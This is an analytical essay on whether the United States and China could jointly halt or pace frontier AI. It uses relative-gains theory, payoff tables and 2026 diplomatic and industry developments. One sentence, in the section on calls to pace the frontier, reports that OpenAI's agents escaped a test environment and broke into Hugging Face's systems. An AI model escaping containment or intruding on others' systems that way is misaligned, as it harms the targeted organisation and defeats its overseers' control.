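# Relative and absolute gains in valuing a mutual renunciation of frontier AI

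## What a state gives up by forgoing frontier AI, alone or together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the programmes that build them. During 2026, company heads, scientists and some officials have argued over whether to slow this work or stop it at some limit. A state that stops forgoes better systems, and if a rival carries on, it also falls behind that rival. If both stop, neither falls behind the other. The same commitment can therefore mean a large loss or a fairly small one, depending on what the rival does, which the state does not control.

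Scholars of international relations have long debated this kind of problem, mostly over trade, arms and alliances. They distinguish a state's absolute gain, measured against its own earlier position, from its relative gain, measured against what its rivals gain. If a trade agreement makes one country 3% richer and its neighbour 5% richer, the first country gains 3% in absolute terms but loses 2 points relative to its neighbour. Whether it should sign depends on which matters more to it. Realists, who stress that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, expect governments to focus on relative gains, since a neighbour that grows faster may become a stronger enemy. Liberal institutionalists think states can often enforce agreements among themselves, so they expect governments to settle for absolute gains more readily.

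Economists have a related idea, the positional good, whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. The view at a concert is an example. If someone near the front stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is less comfortable and has roughly the same view as before. Anyone who then sits down alone sees only backs, but if everyone sits down together, nobody's view gets worse.

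Frontier AI has both absolute and positional value to a state. Its absolute value does not depend on what other countries own, as when a system helps doctors diagnose an illness. Positional value comes from having more AI than rivals have, as when one army can find the flaws in another's software and the other army cannot do the same.

### The cost in numbers

A short formula keeps the two parts separate:

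value to a state = *a* × (own AI level) + *p* × (own AI level − rival's AI level)

The number *a* measures absolute value and *p* measures positional value. A state's level is 1 if it keeps developing at the frontier and 0 if it stops at an agreed limit. A state at level 0 keeps all the AI it had up to the limit, and the formula includes only the value of going further. As an illustration, let *a* be 20 and *p* be 80. These values describe a state for which position matters four times as much as everything else that frontier AI might bring.

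With two states and two choices each, there are four cases. The table gives the value of each case to one state, and its rival's table is the same with the roles exchanged.

| | Rival develops | Rival renounces |
|---|---|---|
| **State develops** | 20 | 100 |
| **State renounces** | −80 | 0 |

If both states develop frontier AI, neither is ahead, so the positional term is 0 and each state scores 20 × 1 + 80 × 0 = 20. A state that develops alone scores 20 × 1 + 80 × 1 = 100, and a state that renounces alone scores 20 × 0 + 80 × (0 − 1) = −80. If both renounce, both terms are 0, so each scores 0.

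When both states develop frontier AI, each has a payoff of 20. A state that forgoes it alone drops to −80, a loss of 100. If its rival forgoes it too, the state drops to 0, a loss of 20. In general, a state loses *a* + *p* by stopping alone and *a* by stopping together with its rival.

A state that gives up its own programme loses 100. Its rival's restraint is worth 80 to it, because a rival that stops can no longer pull ahead or cancel its lead. In a matched halt, each state's restraint therefore makes up for most of the other's loss, leaving each with a net loss of 20.

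It is still 20 short, though, so on these terms alone neither government would have a reason to agree. The formula leaves out the usual reason, which is the shared danger that any one state's programme may harm all states, including its own. An agreement also would not hold by itself. Developing is worth 100 more than renouncing whatever the rival does, so each signatory would always be tempted to cheat.

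If *a* is 0, each state cares only about its relative position. One side's value is then always the exact negative of the other's, so the game is zero-sum and no agreement can leave both better off. Such states would also lose nothing from a matched halt. Concern for relative position makes a halt hard to arrange, but it does not make the halt a large sacrifice once both sides keep it. Much of the disagreement about AI restraint comes from confusing the difficulty of arranging a halt with the sacrifice it requires.

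The formula is simplified. It includes only one rival, while real states may have several. The two states start level and stay level if both renounce, which doesn't fit a state that is ahead or behind. Every step of a lead counts the same, although a lead big enough to disarm the other side might be worth far more than ten leads a tenth of its size. The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker, when in practice private companies build most of the systems and the government would have to restrain them. These simplifications are reasons to distrust the figures of 100 and 20, but they don't undermine the basic point that a state gives up less by renouncing if its rival does too.

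### Renunciation, pause and pacing

Proposals for restraint vary in strictness. Under renunciation, a state commits not to develop AI beyond an agreed limit. A pause stops that work temporarily, and pacing only slows it.

The formula applies to all of these, with smaller amounts. For pacing, if both states drop to a level of 0.5, each has 20 × 0.5 = 10, a loss of 10. If only one slows down, it has 10 − 40 = −30, a loss of 50. For a pause, the table can be read as the value of each year over ten years. Two states that both develop throughout end with 200 each. If both pause for two years, each loses 40. If only one pauses for two years, it loses 200, all that it would otherwise have gained over the decade. That assumes it returns to the front on the day the pause ends, which it probably would not, because its rival would have spent the two years building on its lead. A state can thus lose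 more from a short pause it observes alone than from a permanent halt observed together over any comparable period.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This undercuts the claim that no company can risk slowing down, although a company can slow for a few weeks without changing where its country stands.

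A state gives up less when its developers hold back a finished system than when they don't build one. Several Chinese developers have recently held back systems, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Such steps may reduce misuse, but they leave the state's AI level unchanged because the developer can still build the system, and Alibaba already has. The state therefore loses little of its position, and a rival gains little.

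Each kind of restraint can be unilateral, where a state holds back while its rivals continue, or mutual, where all the rivals concerned hold back. Conditional restraint lies between the two, with a state holding back only while named rivals do the same. It is meant to avoid the −80 in the table. Whether it succeeds depends on how soon the state can notice that a rival has started again and how quickly it can restart its own work.

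### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are the main contenders, meaning states that could reach the frontier soon enough to matter to the others. American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are ahead of Chinese ones, including Tencent, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most other countries have a stake but are not in the race. In July 2026, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology", apparently meaning American limits on chip exports.

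The two governments began to talk about AI in earnest in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Bessent said the American side had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Days later Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI.

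Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. However, Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has made clear what each side would have to tell the other.

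Neither Trump nor Xi offered to limit AI development at the summit. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position. A few hours later Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, a more cooperative position that also set no limit. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Proposals before the Security Council that week had gone further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways of verifying one another's commitments. A conditional promise to stop would need verification, and the September agreement contains none.

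Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump names super intelligence, alongside farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation.

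Bessent gave the most specific report, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act alone in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even if both sides keep to it strictly, each country can still build whatever AI it likes, because the understanding restricts only how militaries use it.

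Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the formula, export controls are an attempt to lower the rival's level without lowering one's own. If they worked completely, they would bring a state the 80 points that a rival's restraint is worth without requiring it to stop anything in return. A government that believes its controls are working has less reason to bargain for a matched halt, and the government they target has more reason to doubt that the other side wants one. The published results of Trump and Xi's September and November meetings contain no permanent, temporary or partial limit on development.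 The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four views of a mutual halt

People who have thought about such a limit hold roughly four views, and some hold more than one. The first is that relative position matters most. Governments mind what their rivals gain, as the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed in a formula, and will refuse any bargain that might leave them behind. The second is that a state loses little through restraint if its rivals match it, because a race that nobody wins brings little benefit. The third is that most of AI's value, in medicine, science and ordinary output, does not depend on rivals, so even a perfectly matched halt would be a heavy loss. The fourth is that a mutual halt favours the leader by fixing its advantage in place. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing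 lean towards this view and see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The four views differ over a few questions of fact. One is whether a lead in AI can become power to coerce other states, since *p* is small if it cannot. Another is how many states could reach the frontier, since a halt between two of them may only let a third get ahead. A third is whether each government can safely rely on the other's promise, a version of which Argentina and Brazil faced when they jointly gave up the option of nuclear weapons.

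## The view that relative position comes first

Realists begin their argument for this view with who matters in world politics. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave states the leading part, ahead of companies and international bodies, because "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate". Private firms build frontier AI, but governments have already stepped in. During 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models and took them off the market for weeks, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The report is from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the two countries to discuss slowing development.

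Realists call the lack of any authority above states "anarchy", which for them does not imply disorder. Since no police force will rescue a weak state from attack, war remains possible even in peacetime, and each state must secure its own survival before it pursues anything else, such as wealth or prestige.

A state's survival depends on its strength relative to other states. An army of 200,000 is ample against a neighbour with 50,000 soldiers but far too small against one with 2 million. Waltz concluded that when two insecure states could both profit from cooperating, each has to ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain were split two to one, he argued, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other.

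Adam Smith saw the same tension two centuries earlier. He thought a neighbour's wealth good for trade, "though dangerous in war and politics", and his case for free trade made an exception for industries a country needs for its defence. Frontier AI is hard to classify as either a defence industry or an ordinary one, because the same general-purpose system can help both a chemist and a military hacker.

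### Grieco's formula

In the 1980s liberal institutionalists accepted that cooperation is hard under anarchy, but argued that international institutions could make it work, mainly by exposing cheats. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that institutions address only a government's fear that its partner will cheat. He argued that governments also fear that an honest partner will gain more from the deal and end up stronger.

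Grieco called such a state a "defensive positionalist". It watches its rank among other states, but it need not want to conquer anyone. Its basic aim is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco expected it to turn down or leave an arrangement in which its partners gain more, even one that brings it large absolute gains. He put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

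U is what the deal is worth to the state, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state subtracts k times the gap from V if its partner gains more, and adds it if the state itself gains more. At k = 0 it would care only about its own gain, but Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher between long-time adversaries, in matters of security, and where a state can easily turn its gains into power. The United States and China are adversaries and the question is one of security, so their k should be high, and higher still if an AI lead gives the power to coerce.

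The earlier table, in which a state scored 100 for developing alone and −80 for renouncing alone, is Grieco's formula with k = 4. Let V be the absolute value of frontier AI to the state, which is 20 if it develops and 0 if it renounces, and let W be the same for its rival. Then:

- developing alone: 20 − 4 × (0 − 20) = 100
- renouncing alone: 0 − 4 × (20 − 0) = −80
- both developing: 20 − 4 × (20 − 20) = 20
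- both renouncing: 0 − 4 × (0 − 0) = 0

k is the positional number *p* divided by the absolute number *a*, here 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Raising k to 10 increases the loss for stopping alone from 100 to 220, but the loss for stopping together with an equally advanced rival stays at 20.

### Lieshout's objections

The Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout accepted the realist premises but disputed the conclusions Grieco drew from them. In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), he imagined a deal that brings a state 25 units and its partner 60. Under Grieco's written rule, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But with k = 0.7, Grieco's formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts.

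The deal's value falls to zero at k = 25 ÷ 35, or about 0.71. It is −10 at k = 1 and −115 at k = 4. The mismatch between the formula and the written rule is worse when the gap is small. If the partner gains 26 to the state's 25, the formula gives 25 − 4 × 1 = 21 even at k = 4, which clearly favors accepting, but under the written rule the state still refuses.

Realists can answer by dropping the rule but keeping the formula, which leaves the more believable claim that governments tolerate small inequalities and reject large ones. But relative gains then block an agreement only when k and the gap are large enough. Since nobody can observe k directly, an analyst can explain any refusal or deal by choosing k after the event.

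Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco left out what a state expects to happen if it makes no deal. A state may resent an ally that gains far more than it does from an alliance against a common enemy, Lieshout argued, but it will still sign if the alliance saves it from certain destruction. Conversely, a state that does well enough without a deal will refuse one even if it would gain more than its partner.

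A government that refuses a mutual halt is left in a race. If each AI programme does expected harm of 15 to every state, a shared danger that the basic table omits, racing is worth 20 − 15 − 15 = −10 to each side, and a matched halt is worth 0. The rivals are level in both cases, so k does not affect the comparison, and a government with k = 400 should prefer the halt just as much as one with k = 4.

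That result depends on the figure of 15. If the expected harm from each programme is below 10, racing is the better choice. People who hold this view tend to rate the shared danger below the danger of falling behind. Treasury Secretary Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Lieshout also offered a replacement for Grieco's formula, in which a state values a weighted mix of its own gain and its lead over the other side, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Up to scale this is Grieco's formula with k = (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so k = 4 corresponds to λ = 0.2. Lieshout added the prediction that states mind gaps more as they come closer to each other in power, and less when one is far ahead, since the strong state feels less threatened and the weak one is reluctant to provoke it.

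If he is right, American concern should be greatest when the lead is smallest. Bessent's statements don't settle the matter. In the spring of 2026 he put the lead at only three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By late May he was telling reporters that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He made the "biggest risk" remark about four weeks later. Either his concern did not ease as the lead seemed to widen, or officials choose such words for their audience. The second seems more likely, and it would make speeches a poor measure of k.

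The political scientists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal have responded to Grieco by asking when relative gains should matter. Powell argued that it depends on whether states can profitably use force against one another, and Snidal that it depends on how many states are in the contest.

### The case for staying ahead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the argument an early and influential form in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). The prize he described was a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims:

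- Some kind of AI could let one superpower dominate the rest.
- American dominance would be a good thing.
- The United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the expense.
- Racing remains its best choice even after rivals react.

People who argue for racing usually defend only the last claim and assume the others. They often add that China would race whatever America did, which makes diplomacy look pointless.

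The evidence for that addition is thin. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking such a system to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese leadership treated AI as one priority among many and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. Chinese developers have moved quickly since then, so that finding may be out of date, but Mateusz's warning that an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win still applies.

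The official case rests on the value of the American lead. In May, Bessent said that keeping it was "of utmost importance" and that it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On that account, a government that gave up its lead would also lose its bargaining power. By September Bessent was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Taken literally, that makes k so high that absolute gains no longer count.

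Allies of the administration give further reasons. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, and said that the country must not lose it to its "biggest adversary" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The same month, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a Senate committee in a prepared statement that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith, 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*).

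### Stopping alone and stopping together

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason is a prediction about China. If the prediction is right, a country that pauses ends up with the −80 in the table, and few people on any side of the debate recommend pausing alone. The prediction doesn't bear on what a country would lose if China paused too, which is 20 in the table.

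The Center for American Progress pointed out that Bessent's remark assumed China would not cooperate. The optimistic reading is therefore that Chinese cooperation could change the American position, though a pessimistic reading is that it would change nothing.

Many arguments against a ban on advanced AI assume that rivals would keep developing it. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a warning that a prohibition would drive research underground or into the hands of "less trustworthy state actors". In a piece published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the analyst Klon Kitchen argues that China, Russia and North Korea "aren't waiting for Mythos", since they already extract what they can from other models and run their own programmes. Kitchen was writing about cyberattacks, which he proposed to deter, but his point could also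 serve as a reason to keep developing AI. That argument and the warning about untrustworthy states would both lose most of their force if those three countries stopped as well.

Other opponents of a ban give reasons that would hold even if the United States had no rivals. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) objected that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs.

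Someone can put relative position first and still treat stopping alone and stopping together as separate questions. In a written statement to a House committee, Mark Beall (2025) urged America to beat China "commercially and militarily" and to get AI to its soldiers in days instead of months or years. He also wrote that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and thought that with proper verification "maybe there could be a deal". Beall accepts Bessent's argument about stopping alone but leaves open whether to stop together.

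Others would probably refuse even that, because they want to stay ahead. When Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason would still apply if China promised to stop and there was proof that it was keeping the promise.

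The arithmetic gives this view some support. The table assumed two equal rivals, but suppose that the leader is at level 1 and the follower at 0.5. While both continue, the leader's position is worth 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.5 = 60. If both then return to the same agreed limit, it is worth 0. The leader loses 60, three times what an equal rival would lose, and 40 of that comes from losing the lead. So k matters even when the halt is perfectly matched. The result is quite different for the follower, and it would be different again if the halt froze both sides at their current levels.

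How much the leader loses from a halt then depends heavily on the size of its lead. If the follower is at 0.9, the leader's position is worth 20 + 80 × 0.1 = 28, so it loses only 8 more than a level rival would. A lead of three to six months looks more like this case than the first, unless AI soon begins to improve itself fast enough to turn a few months' lead into a wide gap. People who expect that have a reason to refuse a mutual halt that people who expect steady progress don't have.

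American conduct this autumn fits Grieco's view better than it fits the idea that Washington will not cooperate at all. Eight days after rejecting a pause, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In November he described a dialogue that would cover testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow development. The two sides can exchange testing methods without either moving ahead, whereas a limit on development would reduce the leader's advantage.

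Beijing also guards against uneven terms. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a commentary that many observers read as a list of conditions. It demanded that Washington first prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies", and called on the two sides to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. A government that feared only the shared danger would have less reason to ask for that proof.

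Worry about relative gains can block much smaller steps than a halt. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leading state may refuse even joint safety research if it would help a rival catch up. Safety and capability often improve together. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful.

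Grieco's rule has trouble explaining why the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Washington gave the technology away because it judged that fewer accidental explosions would make the United States safer too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Lieshout's correction accounts for this easily, because the alternative to sharing was a more dangerous adversary. But sharing the designs barely weakened the US position, so the case is weaker evidence of whether a leading state would give up something it valued.

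### Promises without an enforcer

A realist can accept that a matched halt between level rivals requires little sacrifice and still reject it. A state can only secure the outcome in the table's bottom right cell, where both renounce, if it can count on its rival to keep its commitment. A government that signs is therefore taking a gamble that could end in a matched halt or in being left behind.

With the shared danger still at 15 from each programme, racing is worth −10 and a matched halt 0. If the rival develops in secret while the state keeps its word, the state ends up with −80 − 15 = −95. Signing then beats racing only if the chance of being cheated is below 10 ÷ 95, or about one in ten. At k = 1 the cheated state would end up with −20 − 15 = −35, and it could accept almost a three in ten chance of being cheated.

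Between evenly matched rivals, k mainly affects how confident a government must be that the other side will keep the halt. The more the government cares about its position, the more confidence it needs. The calculation also assumes that a government never finds out if its rival cheats. If it could detect cheating early and restart quickly, it could accept a lower chance that the other side will keep the halt.

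Grieco's critics reply that governments keep more promises than this picture suggests. Lieshout quotes the realist Hans Morgenthau, who observed that states had scrupulously kept to international law in most instances over four hundred years. A state wants others to believe its future promises and threats, so it has a reason to keep its word even when it regrets giving it. Lieshout expected that reason to be strongest where a state has few possible partners and others would notice a breach. A bargain over AI meets the first condition, since the United States and China have hardly anyone else to make it with. It meets the second less well, because a laboratory can train a system inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

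Lieshout also expected states to commit themselves for shorter periods when a promise demands more of them and when the future is harder to predict. A permanent renunciation of frontier AI would demand a great deal, and nobody can predict much about the field five years from now. By that reasoning, a government that worries about its position might be much more willing to sign a renewable pause of a year or two than a permanent renunciation.

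## The view that restraint costs little when rivals match it

In a 1988 article, Grieco argued against scholars who thought cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states. If they were right, a government that could quickly catch a rival cheating and respond in kind would have little reason to refuse a matched halt between equals.

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod explored the idea with computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists to write programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another 200 times. Both players get 3 points in a round if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Over 200 rounds, tit for tat scored best. It is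 a simple program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament, although the entrants had seen the results of the first.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won on total score because its matches rarely sank into long runs of mutual defection. The strategy suits a government that wants to do well, but it offers little to one that only wants to finish ahead of a particular rival.

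Robert Keohane, the leading liberal institutionalist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help governments cooperate even when they can't force compliance. Institutions settle in advance what counts as cheating and gather information on who has complied. They also bring the same governments together so often that a bad reputation hurts a government in later dealings.

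### Adding the shared danger to the table

Institutions can only protect a bargain that is worth having, and between level rivals a halt is worth having only if the shared danger is large enough. Let *d* be the expected harm from each programme to every state. The basic table then becomes:

| | Rival develops | Rival renounces |
|---|---|---|
| **State develops** | 20 − 2*d* | 100 − *d* |
| **State renounces** | −80 − *d* | 0 |

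Even a matched halt is better than a race only when *d* is above 10. A state that stops alone gives up 100 and removes only the danger from its own programme, so stopping alone is worthwhile only when *d* is above 100. When *d* is between 10 and 100, two evenly matched rivals would both gain from a halt that neither would begin alone.

At *d* = 15, the halt is worth 10 more to each state than the race, and a state that secretly breaks the agreement gets 100 − 15 = 85. If positional value rises from 80 to 400, the halt is still worth 10 more than the race, but cheating now brings 405. A higher positional value therefore leaves the benefit of a mutual halt unchanged while increasing the incentive to break it.

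Repetition can make the temptation easier to resist. Suppose the payoffs in the table come every year, and a state that catches its rival cheating goes back to racing for good. If cheating takes a year to discover, the cheating state gets 85 once and then −10 a year instead of 0. Keeping the agreement is better if a state values next year's payoff at 85 ÷ 95, or about 89%, of this year's or more. That threshold falls to 64% if discovery takes three months and rises to 96% if it takes three years, which would require a lot of patience from politicians.

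This reasoning fails if a year's secret lead is enough to disarm the other side, which then has no chance to retaliate in a later round. Tit for tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. A government that misreads a new data centre as a breach and restarts its own work may set off the race it wanted to prevent.

### When winning is worth less than losing costs

So far the formula has counted a lead as a gain of 80 and a lag as a loss of 80. A government that mainly wants to survive might dread being at a rival's mercy but see little value in having a rival at its mercy.

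*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar position from the assumptions of people who want to race. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, the paper argues, a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it, even at the risk of war. A system that could defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which might end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

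On that account, the gain from leading is small. Suppose a lead adds only 10 to a state's payoff, while being behind still subtracts 80. Developing alone is then worth 20 + 10 − *d*, or 30 − *d*, and the other three cells stay as they were. A state whose rival has stopped does better to stop too if *d* is above 30, and a state whose rival is developing does better to develop if *d* is below 100. When *d* is between 30 and 100, the game is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer stopping to racing, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each side wants to cheat even on an honest partner.

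How much trust that takes depends on *d*. If a state must choose without knowing its rival's choice, stopping is better when the chance that the rival also stops is above (100 − *d*) ÷ 70. This threshold is 93% at *d* = 35, 57% at *d* = 60 and 14% at *d* = 90. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so cooperating is better when the chance that the other state cooperates is above one in nine. They concluded that states don't need anything close to perfect proof of each other's compliance.

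They also gave an example in which a government rejects restraint. The government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, despite a 10% risk of human extinction. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back if inspections or a credible treaty could bring the risk of China building it below 10%.

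The weak point is the assumption that governments put little value on a lead. Trump wants to preserve American leadership, and Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei calling in 2024 for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". People who talk like that seem to value a lead at more than 10. If its value goes back to 80, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again for every *d* between 10 and 100. Both sides also have to see the danger. If Washington puts *d* at 60 and Beijing puts it at 15, Beijing still expects to gain 15 by cheating even when a lead is worth only 10, so Washington would trust Beijing only if it misjudged Beijing's view of the danger.

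### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon automate AI research and speed progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

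Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option of slowing down in case it was needed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and by September there were 1,386. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

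Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI added that the world might one day have to control the speed of AI progress, and that it wanted to work out how to do so with other laboratories and open-source developers under American leadership. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), carried both companies' posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous, although his chief scientist had signed the statement.

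In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training on its own and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The next month, Sam Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary slowdown coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. His interest in coordination suggests that OpenAI was not sure it could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

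Amodei gave the fullest argument in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders can check its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone followed.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
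- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. He wrote that coordinated pacing would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". On this view, nobody loses their place because everyone slows down.

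In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. The table can account for that combination. Suppose *d* is 8, too low for a halt to beat a race, so that a full race is worth 20 − 16 = 4 to each state. If both work at half speed, each gets 10 before counting the danger. If the time they gain also cuts the danger from each programme to a quarter, from 8 to 2, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. Pacing then beats both the race, at 4, and the halt, at 0. This result depends on the guess that slower work is disproportionately safer. If the danger fell only by half, along with the speed, each state would get 10 − 8 = 2, and racing would be better.

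Outsiders doubted the motives of the AI leaders calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The sceptics have a fair point, but OpenAI's pause is harder to explain that way. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation had set it back competitively. In the same post, Altman and his colleagues argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and they proposed common limits that every developer would have to meet.

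Agreement on the details has been slow. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those measures might help outsiders see what a company is doing, but a company can satisfy all of them and still work at full speed. In October, Altman walked employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in The Information, stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

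### A model of racing and pausing

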